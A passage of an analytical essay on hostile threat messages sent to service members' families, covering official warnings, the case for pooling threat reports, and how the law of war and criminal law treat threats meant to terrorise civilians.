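The Navy's April notice, which warned that hostile actors were trying to influence its readers, went out ten days before the Bahrain messages. Some recipients of the messages had read the notice and others presumably had not, which created an accidental test of whether a warning helps. Nobody has said whether those who had read it were calmer. The notice also told people not to reply to suspicious messages, but one recipient, who either hadn't seen that advice or ignored it, wrote back "Good luck". Not replying is useful because it leaves the sender unable to tell whether a message frightened anyone or even arrived.

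Officials have done less to reduce a threat's effect on people once it arrives. The U.S. Navy's August notice gives families several ways to report a threat, including a 24-hour duty desk and an app that accepts anonymous tips. Neither notice mentions counselling, time off or help with moving house. This is a gap because a family that reports a threat and hears nothing more is still frightened. The Strategic Bombing Survey listed relief work among the things that sustained German morale, but it did not measure the effect of relief work alone.

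Handling threats collectively could show how often senders act on them, which no family can find out alone. In an earlier example with invented numbers, a soldier would leave the army if the chance of serious harm to a child was above 0.5 per cent. If investigators had logged 1,000 threatened families and none had been harmed, the true risk per family would be very unlikely to exceed 0.3 per cent, and the soldier would have good reason to stay. A single unit that knew only of its own 100 threatened families, all unharmed, could rule out only risks above 3 per cent. It would take about 600 families to rule out risks above 0.5 per cent.

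This assumes that the sender's behaviour doesn't change, and that the families who report threats are typical of those who receive them. Publishing the pooled record would also show people if senders had begun to act on their threats, which commanders might not welcome. But secrecy also keeps information from the people being threatened. The naval investigators who refused to say how many people received the Bahrain messages may have had good reasons for keeping the number from Iran, but they kept it from the sailors as well. The record would also help commanders recognise forged accusations.

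### What the law of war says

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, bans acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among the civilian population. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the treaty, but lawyers generally regard the rule as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

*Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), written by two American military lawyers and published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, explains the ban on terrorising civilians. A threat can break the ban without any attack. The international court that tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo defined terror as "extreme fear". Prosecutors must show that the accused specifically intended terror, not just that they knew it was likely. They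 don't have to show that anyone was terrified, so a threat that failed completely could still be illegal.

Fear that is a by-product of a lawful attack doesn't count as terror, so some threats to soldiers' families may be legal. If a text tells a sailor's mother that missiles will soon hit a naval base, she is a civilian, but the attack it announces may be lawful because the base is a military target. The judges in another Bosnian case, against Radovan Karadžić, said that legitimate attacks on combatants are not terror. The Lieber Institute's *Warnings in Contemporary Conflict* (2026), an analysis of Israeli evacuation orders in Lebanon, argues that Article 51 doesn't distinguish between lawful and unlawful violence, so announcing a legal attack in order to terrify people could still break the rule. A threat to kill the mother or the sailor's children doesn't raise this problem, because nobody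 may lawfully attack them.

According to the same analysis, conduct designed to force people to do something through fear may fall under the ban, and courts can infer that purpose from the circumstances. Signs include a warning that civilians had no realistic way to act on, or one that presented the harm as inevitable. Handala's suggestion that people say their final goodbyes fits both. Many of the recipients were service members, though, and the rule protects only civilians. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha (2023), legal advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross, write in *Foghorns of war* that the law doesn't forbid frightening enemy troops in general. It does forbid threats to kill or torture prisoners, and announcements that nobody will be allowed to surrender.

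Lawyers disagree about how many people a threat must be meant to frighten. The 2025 Lieber Institute article cites judgments in which "civilian population" includes individual civilians, and concludes that a threat to one person can be enough. Brown's law dissertation, *Digital Psychological Operations and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2023), cites the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law of cyber warfare. They agreed that terrifying one person or a few is not enough unless the aim is to terrorise a large part of the population. On their reading, a researched threat to one pilot's wife might not violate Article 51(2), while the same threat to 20,000 families would be easier to condemn, so using AI to send more threats would strengthen the legal case against the sender.

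The article covers only violence and threats of violence, so it mostly excludes harassment that threatens no violence. Such harassment can still ruin a life, and includes abuse, publishing someone's address, locking them out of a bank account and forging an allegation of misconduct. The Russian texts telling Ukrainian parents that their sons were dead are no better covered, because they lied about a death rather than threatening one.

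The Fourth Geneva Convention goes further for some relatives. Article 33 bans "all measures of intimidation" against protected persons, which could cover harassment without any threat of violence. But it protects only civilians in the hands of a foreign power, so it covers Ukrainian soldiers' parents living under Russian occupation but not a family at home in Virginia. In its commentary, the Red Cross interprets the separate ban on collective punishment to include "harassment of any sort". Brown thinks this is too broad, because he found no English-language military manual that supported it and because the Special Court for Sierra Leone left the question open.

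Ordinary criminal law fills part of the gap. In England, threatening to kill the recipient or a third person carries up to ten years in prison if the sender meant the recipient to fear it would happen. But police can seldom arrest a sender in Tehran or Moscow. No international court appears to have convicted anyone for threats by message alone, and the judges in the Galić case declined to rule on threats. Pontus Winther, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, argues in the Swedish Defence University's *Strong legal protection against communication influence in war* (2019) that few people realise threats in war, for example against health workers in Syria, can be crimes.

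After reading about the texts to Ukrainian parents, Lucas Scarasso, then a law student, argued in an article for the Modern War Institute that the United States should promise never to use electronic warfare directly against the families of enemy soldiers. He wanted it to press its allies to do the same until the practice became customary law. He thought the United States would lose little, since it would give up one psychological tool and keep the others. He also thought the promise would make allies more willing to fight alongside the United States and enemy soldiers more willing to surrender to it, as its reputation for treating prisoners well had done in the Gulf War of 1991. His view that little would be lost fits the evidence, because nobody has shown that threatening families wins anything. But the states most likely to send such threats already use front groups to deny them, and a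 customary rule would do little against a sender whom nobody can identify.
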